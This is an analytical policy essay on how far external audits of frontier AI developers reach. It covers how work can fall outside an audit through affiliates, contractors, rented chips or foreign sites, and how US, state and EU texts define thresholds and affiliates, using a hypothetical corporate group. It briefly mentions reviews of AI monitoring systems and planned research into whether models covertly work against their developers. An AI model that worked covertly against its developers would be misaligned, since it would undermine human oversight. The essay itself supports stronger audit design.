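# The scope of external audits of AI developers, and work moved to entities outside it

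## What an external audit covers and how work can fall outside it

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside party with access to non-public information examines the developer's safety and security claims or its compliance with the law. The developers discussed here, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the software around them. An audit's scope consists of the entities, sites, models, activities and period it covers, and the auditor's conclusions apply only within that scope. A large developer may belong to a group of companies, buy services from other firms and rent chips in several countries, so work with the same risks can fall inside or outside the scope, depending on who does it and where. Relocation here means moving work from an entity or site inside the scope to one outside it, whatever the motive.

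### Audit, evaluation and internal audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An audit, under its definition, is a systematic, evidence-based process that may draw on both and ends in a stated degree of assurance.

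A model evaluation is much narrower. It tests what one model does under set conditions, such as whether it will give expert help with a biological weapon. It does not show who can copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), who can overrule a decision to delay a release, or whether the company has a second model it has not submitted for testing. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone draws a wrong conclusion about a whole organisation from one isolated part of it. They want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as software, partly because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

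Internal audit is part of a company's own governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who report directly to the board, which approves their plan of work, and who are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire an outside firm to do this job, so an audit by an outside firm may still be an internal audit. Because an internal audit serves the company's own board, it too may not cover a sister company with a different board.

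Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that external checks still largely missed the risks of developers using frontier models internally before release. Outside reviewers have since begun to examine this internal use. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents.

### Who now asks for one

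Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028. In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require similar yearly audits of large developers nationwide, but no federal proposal of this kind had become law by late November 2026 (Tam, *United States*).

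President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord includes an external auditor or evaluator among its four layers of control, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Companies have also made their own pledges. Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November.

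Two California laws of September 2026 regulate who may conduct certain AI audits and require each audit report to state its scope and objectives, but they do not require any developer to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Abroad, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

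External audits vary widely in scope. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it during their visit, and they did not verify the fixes OpenAI later reported. Because the terms specified the system and the date, the findings apply only to the monitoring system as it was up to 21 July.

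OpenAI's November agreements divide the work by topic. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes to their access" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A narrow scope can be sensible, since a small team may learn more from studying one training run than from surveying the whole company. But as ITPro describes them, none of the four topics is an inventory of the models, sites and companies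 where similar work goes on.

### The stages of a developer's work

The seven stages an auditor may care about differ greatly in the computing power they need. The last column of the table shows the usual pattern, but individual projects vary.

| Stage | What the developer does | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Tries out designs, data and training methods | Little for one small experiment, a large cluster for a full programme |
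| Training | Trains a new model on a broad data set | A large cluster for weeks or months |
| Further training | Fine-tunes the model on narrower data, or applies reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks | Anything from one server to a large cluster |
| Evaluation | Tests the model's capabilities and safeguards | Often a few servers, more for long tests with many agents |
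| Internal use | Runs the model for its own staff, for example to write code or help build the next model | A few servers for a small team, a cluster for the whole company |
| Storage of weights | Keeps copies of the trained model | Almost none |
| Release | Serves the model to customers, or publishes the weights | Large clusters for a popular service, almost none for publishing weights |

US laws on frontier models generally use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), which would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. Few sites can host such a run, and it leaves traces in electricity bills, chip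 purchases and staff calendars.

Storing a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Anyone with a copy and a few suitable servers can test the model, use it or fine-tune it on a small scale, far from the cluster that trained it. An audit that lists only the developer's biggest data centres would cover the main training run but could miss much of what happens to the model afterwards.

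The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats these smaller stages as risky too. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a model's development, storage, use or deployment, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. It also requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and how they secure unreleased weights. Setting an audit's scope by the size of the computers involved will therefore leave out activities that the Act addresses.

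### Four ways out of scope

Work can fall outside an audit because another company in the same group does it. Groups divide their work for ordinary reasons, such as when a start-up keeps its legal identity after a takeover or a joint venture needs separate accounts. The same structure allows an owner to train a model in a company that the audit's terms do not name. The organisation chart may look identical in both cases, so the auditor may still need to examine a sister company that has a convincing business reason to exist.

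Developers hire contractors, which are separately owned firms, to run evaluations or supply training tasks because those firms have skills the developer lacks, and outside testing can itself be a safety measure. But a developer could also ask a contractor to run the experiments it would least like an auditor to see, and leave the logs on the contractor's machines. Auditors cannot treat every contractor as suspect, since that would discourage useful testing. A contractor's access to the model still needs checking, however, because weights stolen from an honest contractor can do as much damage as weights stolen from the developer.

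Computing capacity can also be undeclared, meaning that the developer has not disclosed it to the auditor. The auditor's list can go out of date when a team rents cloud capacity for a fortnight to meet a deadline, or when a research group keeps an old cluster running after everyone else has moved on. A developer could also rent chips through another firm and train a model there without telling the auditor. An outdated list and a concealed training run leave the same discrepancy between the work done and the capacity listed, so the auditor has to investigate to find out which one explains it.

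The last way is to do the work in another country. Cheap electricity, available land and local engineers draw data centres abroad, and some customers insist that their data stay within national borders. Location can also decide which law applies. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". A developer might choose a foreign site because the home regulator has no power there, or because local secrecy rules would keep an auditor out. If the auditor cannot get in, work done there remains unexamined, whatever the company's reason for going abroad.

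These routes are easy to combine. For example, a foreign subsidiary may rent unlisted chips in a data centre and let a contractor run tests on them. Adding the subsidiary to the audit's terms would still leave out the data centre and the contractor.

The developer's motive matters most because it affects which evidence the auditor can trust. A developer that forgot to list a cluster will usually add it when asked, but one that is hiding a cluster will give a business reason for leaving it out. That reason may well be true, so the auditor also needs records from suppliers, landlords or banks. If auditors acted only on proof of bad faith, they would leave unintentional gaps open, and anyone could use those gaps to hide work.

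### Accuracy and completeness

An auditor checks a disclosure's accuracy by finding out whether the developer's description of each listed item is true. Checking completeness means looking for items that should be in the scope but that the developer has not listed. If a developer declares twelve models, even careful testing of those twelve will not reveal a thirteenth.

Financial auditors check that recorded sales are real by starting from entries in the accounts and looking for the deliveries behind them. To check that no sales are missing from the accounts, they work in the other direction, from delivery records to entries. A test for omissions has to start from a source other than the records being tested. An AI auditor can use a cloud provider's invoices, for example, and trace each one to a training run or an experiment in the developer's records.

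In an invented example, a group has two subsidiaries, Alder Models and Alder Research. The law requires Alder Models to be audited, which makes it the covered developer. The audit's terms for 2028 name that company, its two data centres and its three models. The auditor tests all three models, interviews staff, inspects the security of the weights and reports that Alder Models has substantially complied with the law. The report is accurate, but it does not cover a fourth model, which Alder Research has trained on rented chips and which engineers across the group use every day.

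The Illinois text allows this result. It combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large enough to need an audit, but the safety framework that the auditor checks applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". If Alder Research trained its model with more than 10^26 operations, it could well be a large frontier developer itself and need a separate audit. Readers cannot tell from the report on Alder Models whether anyone has commissioned one.

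Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor relies on information from the company, and judge that audits at the grades that could rule out serious deception are not yet feasible. So for now, an auditor can give much firmer assurance about what a developer has shown it than about what the developer may have left out.

### Evidence of deliberate relocation

The laws, audit announcements and news reports cited here include no documented case of an AI developer moving work to escape an audit. This is weak evidence that developers would not do it, because the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and a developer under a voluntary audit hardly needs to move work when it can negotiate terms that leave the work out. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already have substantial influence over the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information.

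The concern that developers could move work outside an audit's scope rests on incentives, legal texts and cases from other industries. Audits cost money and can produce unwelcome findings, so developers have a reason to limit them. Legal duties apply to particular companies, models and places, so a developer may be able to avoid them by moving work elsewhere. Auditors may also be reluctant to press for a wider scope. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they watch what they say about a company, "because we want them to let us back in".

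The same report draws a parallel with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI audits will repeat the mistake. The bond sellers chose their examiner but did not hide what they were selling, so the case supports only the general point that a company will influence its own examination if it can.

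Developers also seem unlikely to move their largest projects in secret, because a training run of 70 million chip-hours needs a great deal of hardware and many people, any of whom might talk. Copying the weights to another company and fine-tuning or using the model there takes far less hardware and far fewer people. If developers do deliberately move work, they are more likely to move these smaller stages.

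## What triggers an audit and whom it binds

Lawmakers can base a legal duty to be audited on a developer's name, its size, the computing power used to make one of its models, or the computing cluster it runs. A developer can change any of these facts by moving work to another entity, and each trigger misses a different kind of move.

| Trigger | Example | Relocation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A named company | The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Work moved to any company not on the list, including a new subsidiary |
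| A company above a revenue or spending threshold | California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue | Work moved to a company whose money does not count, such as many joint ventures |
| A model above a computing threshold | The 10^26 operations in US frontier laws | Training split between companies, and use of a finished model by a company that did not train it |
| A listed cluster | The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | Work moved to rented chips or spread over several smaller clusters |

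A list of names is easy to apply, since nobody has to measure anything and no listed company can escape the audit by falling below a threshold. But a company name refers to only one legal person, so it doesn't cover a subsidiary founded after the signing or a firm that buys the signatory's research arm. The list also omits developers that become important later.

A size threshold applies to newcomers automatically, but one based on revenue, like California's, does not cover a developer that spends heavily and sells nothing. A laboratory with billions from investors and a powerful unreleased model would fall below the threshold because it has no revenue.

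Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second at a single site, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A developer with 60,000 chips in each of two cities would not have had to report either cluster. The order did not require audits, but an audit requirement with the same trigger would have the same gap.

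The US laws on frontier models apply only to developers that meet both a model threshold and a size threshold. This exempts small companies and large companies that do no frontier work. It also gives developers more ways to leave the audited group, because falling below either threshold is enough.

### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers should direct frontier rules at the large companies that build the models, instead of relying on the properties of individual models. They suggested yearly spending of $1 billion on AI research and development as an example of a trigger.

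Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has become a poorer guide to what the model can do. Developers now get large gains from letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which the training figure does not capture. They also point out that many risks come from the company's conduct, such as how well it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models, and that this conduct stays the same when one model replaces another. A spending trigger would also exempt small firms. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, praised the bill for the same reason.

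One strong argument for attaching the duty to a company is that an audit can then cover early research, internal use and storage of weights without anyone having to show which model they belong to. But spending is a rough measure of danger. A company may spend billions on models that rank advertisements, while an efficient competitor trains something more dangerous for much less. Accountants also have some freedom in how they divide the cost of chips between research and serving customers.

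Critics add that companies could split themselves up to stay below a threshold. Whether this would work depends on how the law defines control of one company by another. Even if no company splits itself up, a rule aimed at "the entity" must specify which entity it covers. The FRONTIER Act only partly matches Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. It sorts developers into tiers by spending, but a company can be in a tier only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold.

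### Counting training compute

California's SB 53 and the July 2026 text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like the Illinois Act, both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. Neither specifies how to measure the total, and two methods are common.

An auditor can estimate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The earlier figure of 70 million H100 chip-hours for a 10^26 run is based on chips achieving 40 per cent of their top speed. At 35 per cent, the same chip-hours give 0.88 × 10^26 operations, and the developer has no frontier model. A small disagreement about efficiency can therefore decide whether the law applies.

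The alternative is to estimate operations from the model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 17 × 10^12, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count. The auditor should run both calculations, since a large gap between them may point to a run that the developer left out.

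The harder disputes are about which computing power to count. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the large one (distillation). Much of the smaller model's ability then comes from the large model's computing power, but the definition doesn't clearly count that power toward the smaller model's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

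The FRONTIER Act covers models trained on another model's outputs only in its section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a dangerous model. An order would also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs. The audit sections contain no such extension. Under the July text, a developer could therefore distil a frontier model into one below the threshold, and the second model would fall outside the framework that the auditor checks.

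The bill also has a circular definition. Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it counts any "other substantial modification" towards the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, so one must already know that a model is a frontier model to decide whether the change counts. The definition also fits badly with work that stays inside the company, where a model may change a great deal without any change in its deployment. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write detailed criteria within 180 days, which might fix these problems.

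The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when reviewing the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is usually a reason to lower the threshold.

### One model trained by two companies

In a hypothetical example, the Alder group splits a model's training between two companies. Alder Research trains the model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and hands the weights to Alder Models, which applies a further 0.5 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used 10^26 itself.

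Under one interpretation of the FRONTIER Act, Alder Models has trained a frontier model. The bill counts the original run plus any tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording suggests that a developer who starts from another company's model must count that model's computing total toward its own. Alder Research would have no duties, because its model stopped at 0.7 × 10^26.

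A lawyer for Alder Models would answer that the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and that Alder Models used only half of that quantity. California's wording gives this answer more support because its definition depends on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. If the lawyer is right, the model counts as a frontier model, but no entity counts as its frontier developer.

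The companies' plans could change the result. Both texts also cover a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. If the group intended from the start to go past 10^26, Alder Research arguably initiated that training when it began the base run. An auditor would look for budgets, chip reservations and training plans that cover both steps.

I think the FRONTIER Act is better read as counting the whole model, since its reference to a preceding model would otherwise have very little effect. Awkwardly, this could mean that a student group that uses one server to fine-tune a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer. The group would be far too small to need an audit, but it could have to publish a report when it released the result.

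This interpretation would also let a corporate group choose which company has the duty, since the duty would fall on whichever company performs the last substantial step. The bill adds together affiliates' money but not their computing power. The Alder group could assign the final reinforcement learning to a subsidiary with ten employees. That subsidiary would be the covered developer, and most of the people and records an auditor needs would be elsewhere in the group.

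European law would treat the same facts differently. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Alder Research's base model took seven times that. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power. The modification here takes 71 per cent, so both companies would have a provider's duties if they placed their versions on the EU market.

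### What the laws and the Accord cover

Of the six texts in the table, only the Illinois statute now legally requires developers to commission a yearly audit. For the other five, the last column shows what access, if any, an outside examiner has. The table gives each text's status as of December 2026.

| Text and status | Whose money counts | Who carries the duty | Whose records and staff an outsider may see |
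|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: signed July 2026, first audits in 2028 | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | The large frontier developer | Those needed to check the developer's own framework; access to an affiliate is open to argument |
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year | The large frontier developer, which must publish a framework | No audit, so no auditor's right of access |
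| New York RAISE Act: signed December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | As amended, revenue of the developer and its affiliates, above $500 million | The large frontier developer | No audit, so no auditor's right of access |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925: a bill under revision | Revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over 36 months | The developer that trained the model or began to | Everything "reasonably necessary", with no express right against affiliates |
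| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Nobody's; the Act uses training compute and other signs of capability | The provider | The Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model, if need be through independent experts |
| White House Accord: signed September 2026, voluntary | Nobody's | The signatories, with no legal force | Whatever each company agrees to |

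Under the other US texts, as in Illinois, whether a developer counts as large depends on the whole group's finances, but only the developer has duties. A small subsidiary of a rich parent therefore cannot avoid these duties because its own finances are modest. The parent has no duties unless it has also trained a frontier model, even though it may control the budget and own the data centres.

The EU defines a "provider" as the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that orders a model from a sister company and sells it under its own name is therefore the provider, but it may hold few of the training records because the sister company did the work. The provider's duties largely do not apply to models that never reach the market, including those a developer keeps for its own research.

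Because the Accord is voluntary, a signatory can extend its promise to its whole group, its contractors and its foreign sites, but nobody can compel it to do so. An auditor working under the Accord therefore has only the access that the contract grants.

### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would require a "large" frontier developer to publish a safety framework and pay an outside party for a yearly compliance audit. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months.

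The "very large" tier starts at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. A developer in this tier would also retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework and controls are adequate. This review would go further than a compliance audit, which checks only whether the developer kept its own commitments. The organisation would report at least every six months.

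Some developers could train a frontier model without having to be audited. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a training run of 70 million chip-hours would cost $175 million. If a company did one such run and little else, its spending would stay far below the $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would still require it to report serious incidents and to publish a report before releasing the model.

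Spending includes the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The bill counts these costs whether the company expenses or capitalises them, so moving a cost from one year's accounts to another would achieve little. But it counts only money paid or incurred "in interstate or foreign commerce". If a French subsidiary pays a French landlord with money it earned in France, the group could argue that the payment falls into neither category. Moving work abroad might then lower the spending figure that determines the developer's tier.

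The text also does not specify how to treat payments between companies in the same group. Suppose Alder Research spends $2 billion on chips and Alder Models pays it $2 billion to use them. Adding the two companies' spending gives $4 billion, although only $2 billion left the group. Consolidated accounts remove such internal payments, and a regulation should specify whether the threshold calculation does the same.

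The bill's test applies on the first day of each month and covers the preceding 36 months. The bill does not specify whether a company that the group sold last month still counts as an affiliate for the 35 months before that. If the company no longer counts, selling it could take the developer out of the top tier immediately.

### The definition of an affiliate

All of this depends on which companies are affiliates. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act omits "directly" and defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Its definitions section does not define control.

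Taken literally, this excludes the simplest case, a directly owned subsidiary. Suppose Alder Models owns all the shares in Alder Chips, which runs its data centres. No company stands between them, so Alder Models does not control Alder Chips through an intermediary. If Alder Models puts a holding company between them, Alder Chips becomes an affiliate. The group could remove Alder Chips from the count again by dissolving the holding company.

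Alder Models and Alder Research are sister companies if Alder Holdings directly owns both. Calling Alder Holdings the intermediary that links them would stretch the word, since an intermediary normally stands between the controlling company and the one it controls, and Alder Holdings is the controlling company.

A court might well reject the literal result. There is no sensible reason to count a distant subsidiary and ignore a close one, and the sponsors plainly wanted to measure corporate groups. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes both thresholds as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct ownership. But the fuller wording appears in California's law and in federal securities rules, so a company could argue that Congress left out "directly" on purpose. Courts are also wary of extending a law beyond its wording when it carries penalties,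 which here reach $1 million per violation per day.

The wording looks to me like a shortened version of the usual formula, and I expect a court would include a directly held subsidiary if it could. But the company would have a serious argument against this, and litigation over one omitted word could last for years. Congress could remove the doubt by adopting California's definition.

### A worked example with a sister company and a joint venture

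Suppose Alder Models has trained a frontier model and spent $7 billion on AI development in 36 months. Its sister company, Alder Research, spent $4 billion. The group's revenue over the same period was $6 billion, and there are no payments between group companies to subtract.

Counted alone, Alder Models spends less than the $10 billion threshold, so it would not be a very large frontier developer even if it earned all of the group's revenue. It would be a large frontier developer, assuming its own revenue passed $50 million, and would need the yearly compliance audit. Including its sister's spending brings the total to $11 billion. The group's revenue of $6 billion also exceeds the $5 billion revenue threshold, so Alder Models would then be very large and would also need a verification organisation.

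In a variant of this example, a joint venture in which the Alder group holds 40 per cent takes the place of Alder Research. The venture also spent $4 billion, and the group's revenue is still $6 billion. The outcome then depends entirely on whether the group controls the venture.

| Assumption | Spending counted | Result for Alder Models |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | $7 billion | Large |
| Alder Research counts as an affiliate | $7 billion + $4 billion = $11 billion | Very large |
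| 40% joint venture, group does not control it | $7 billion | Large |
| 40% joint venture, group controls it through its rights over the board | $7 billion + $4 billion = $11 billion | Very large |
| 40% joint venture, only the group's share counts | $7 billion + $1.6 billion = $8.6 billion | Large |

The FRONTIER Act does not provide for the last calculation, because it counts all of the venture's spending if the venture is an affiliate and none if it is not. The group might still have to count money it paid towards the venture's AI work as its own spending. If it paid 40 per cent of the costs, that would again give $8.6 billion.

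A joint venture could therefore do $4 billion of frontier work without moving Alder Models into the top tier. If the venture trained a frontier model, it would itself be a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $50 million, its own spending would make it a large one, and it would need a separate compliance audit. If it did only research, evaluation and smaller training runs, it would need no audit.

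The literal meaning of "affiliate" affects the second row too. If Alder Holdings directly owns both sister companies and a court decides that it is not an intermediary, Alder Research's $4 billion would not be counted. Alder Models would then qualify only as large, even though no one had moved any work.

### Access to affiliates and contractors

The group's size does not settle the auditor's access. The compliance auditor "shall be granted timely access" to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the sentence does not specify who must grant it. An auditor could argue that the duty extends to a sister company whose engineers trained part of the model. But only a frontier developer can be fined for violating that section, so if Alder Research has trained no frontier model, the government cannot penalize it for refusing an interview.

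The clause for verification organisations is clearer and narrower, since it requires the very large developer to grant access. Alder Models can instruct its subsidiary to open its files, but it usually cannot instruct its parent or sister company to do so. The auditor can insist that Alder Models ask them for access, and can treat a refusal as a limit on the audit.

The FRONTIER Act requires the compliance report to assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for ensuring that "the developer, its employees, and its contractors" implement the framework. The reference to contractors gives the auditor a reason to examine contracts, training records and the developer's checks on outside firms, but no express right to enter a contractor's office or search its servers.

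That list omits affiliates, but a sister company may also be a contractor. Large corporate groups often have service agreements under which one company supplies staff or computing power to another. An auditor who finds such an agreement can bring the sister company's work under the contractor clause without deciding whether it is an affiliate.

The bill leaves the effects of passing a model to another company uncertain. It defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, but excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a testing firm without having to publish a report about it. This exclusion is reasonable, since publicity would discourage early testing, but it also means that the public reports will not list every outside company that holds the weights.

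A developer's duties when an affiliate uses its model depend on whether the affiliate counts as a third party. If it does, giving it the model for everyday use is a deployment, and the developer must publish a report. Otherwise, the use might count as internal, but the bill's duties concern the developer's own internal use. Hundreds of engineers at Alder Research could be using Alder Models' system every day while the two companies argue over whether that use is internal.

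A sale of the model creates a wider gap. The framework must apply to each frontier model "of such developer". If Alder Models trains a model and transfers it to a sister company that has never trained one, the sister company is not a frontier developer, and Alder Models can argue that the model is no longer its own. The bill does require a new disclosure statement by the date of any such transfer, which would at least signal to the Commerce Department that something had changed.

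### Ownership disclosure and limits on the audit

The disclosure statement would help an auditor find owners. A large frontier developer must register with the Under Secretary and renew its statement every year. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who holds a beneficial interest of 5 per cent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement must name only current owners of 50 per cent or more.

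The statement gives the developer's trading names, its main place of business and its offices in the United States, so a research office abroad may not appear. It need not list subsidiaries, sister companies, models or data centres. A partner that owns 40 per cent of a subsidiary of a publicly traded group could also be missing from the form. The register is a good place to start looking for a parent, but an auditor who wants to know what else that parent owns will need company registers and group accounts.

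The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. That is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI, although a public register would make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company was missing.

The two kinds of examination also differ in what they must disclose about their own limits. A verification organisation's report must describe its scope, the period, the materials reviewed, the methods used, and any material limitation on scope, access or information. If Alder Research refused to hand over training logs that mattered to the assessment, the report would have to disclose the refusal. The published version may leave out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the character of what is missing and give a reason.

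The compliance auditor's report need only describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no express duty to report a refusal or a restriction on scope. The auditor may mention one anyway, and professional standards may require it. In the worked example, leaving the joint venture out of the count lets Alder Models avoid both the closer examination and the rule that would have required a report to mention what the examiner could not see.

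The sponsors could have written the audit sections the way they wrote the provisions on emergency orders. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them to do the prohibited work. It would also still apply to the model after fine-tuning or merging with other models. The definition of affiliate has the same flaw here, but it matters less, because a directly owned subsidiary that knowingly continued the work would be bound as someone acting with the developer. The audit sections have no similar clause for the auditor to rely on.

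One reason for the difference is that an emergency order responds to an imminent danger, while a yearly audit is routine. Another is that a right to inspect every company in a conglomerate could be costly and intrusive. A narrower clause could require access only to affiliates that train, modify, store or use the developer's frontier models, which would be enough for most cases.

### The state laws if the bill passes

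A federal law could also end the Illinois audits. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

For this purpose the bill uses a much wider definition of developer, which includes any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use. The bill would therefore protect more companies from state audit laws than it would require to have a federal audit. For example, Alder Research could own a frontier model that it did not train and have no federal audit duty, and Illinois could not require an audit either.

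That part of the bill is changing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revised version has "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The full text had not been published as of 29 November, so people outside the drafting process cannot yet tell whether it also fixes the definition of an affiliate.

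The July text does not include the three-year limit on state laws that some reports mention. That limit was in the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator who criticised such a limit in early December.

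The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a reintroduced version may differ further from the July text. A developer planning for 2028 should assume for now that the Illinois audit will go ahead, and check how any later federal text defines an affiliate.

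## Drawing the boundary of the corporate group

However a law defines an affiliate, someone still has to decide which companies the audit will examine. The auditor can list every entity with a meaningful link to the covered developer, then include those that pass a test of control and any others that do covered work. Covered work means anything the audit would examine if the developer did it itself, such as training, fine-tuning or testing a frontier model, using it internally, or storing its weights.

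The list has to come first because a test of control can only sort companies that the auditor already knows about.

### Listing the linked entities

Ownership is usually the easiest link to trace, using company registers and the notes to group accounts. The auditor should follow shareholdings up to the ultimate parent and then down again, since a chart that starts at the developer will not include its sister companies. Registers of directors show which companies share directors. A shareholders' agreement may give an investor more board seats than its stake suggests.

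One company can depend on another financially even when neither owns shares in the other. A developer might lend to a start-up, guarantee its lease on a computing cluster, or pay it in computing credits. An exclusive contract can create a similar dependence by requiring one company to sell only to the other or to buy all its computing power from it.

An AI auditor has more reason than a financial auditor to look for shared staff and model weights. Secondment agreements and payrolls show which engineers work for one company while another pays them. Licences and access records show which outside accounts can download or run a model. A trained model fits on a single drive, so a company with five employees and no revenue could hold one, and may matter more to an AI audit than a subsidiary with thousands of staff.

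The threshold for listing an entity can be low, such as a 5 per cent stake, one shared director or any access to unreleased weights. Most entities will drop out once the auditor establishes that they do no covered work. Each entry also needs dates. In an audit of 2028, a laboratory sold in March belongs on the list until the sale, and one founded in November belongs on it from its founding.

### Tests of control

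The FRONTIER Act does not define control, and the parties to a voluntary audit can choose any test for it. Accountants, bank supervisors, labour lawyers and courts have each developed their own tests.

Counting shares is the simplest method, and two auditors who use it will usually get the same answer. A company with more than half of the votes in another company can normally appoint that company's board. But a partner with 45 per cent may run a venture through a management contract, and the founders of a new company can divide the shares however they like.

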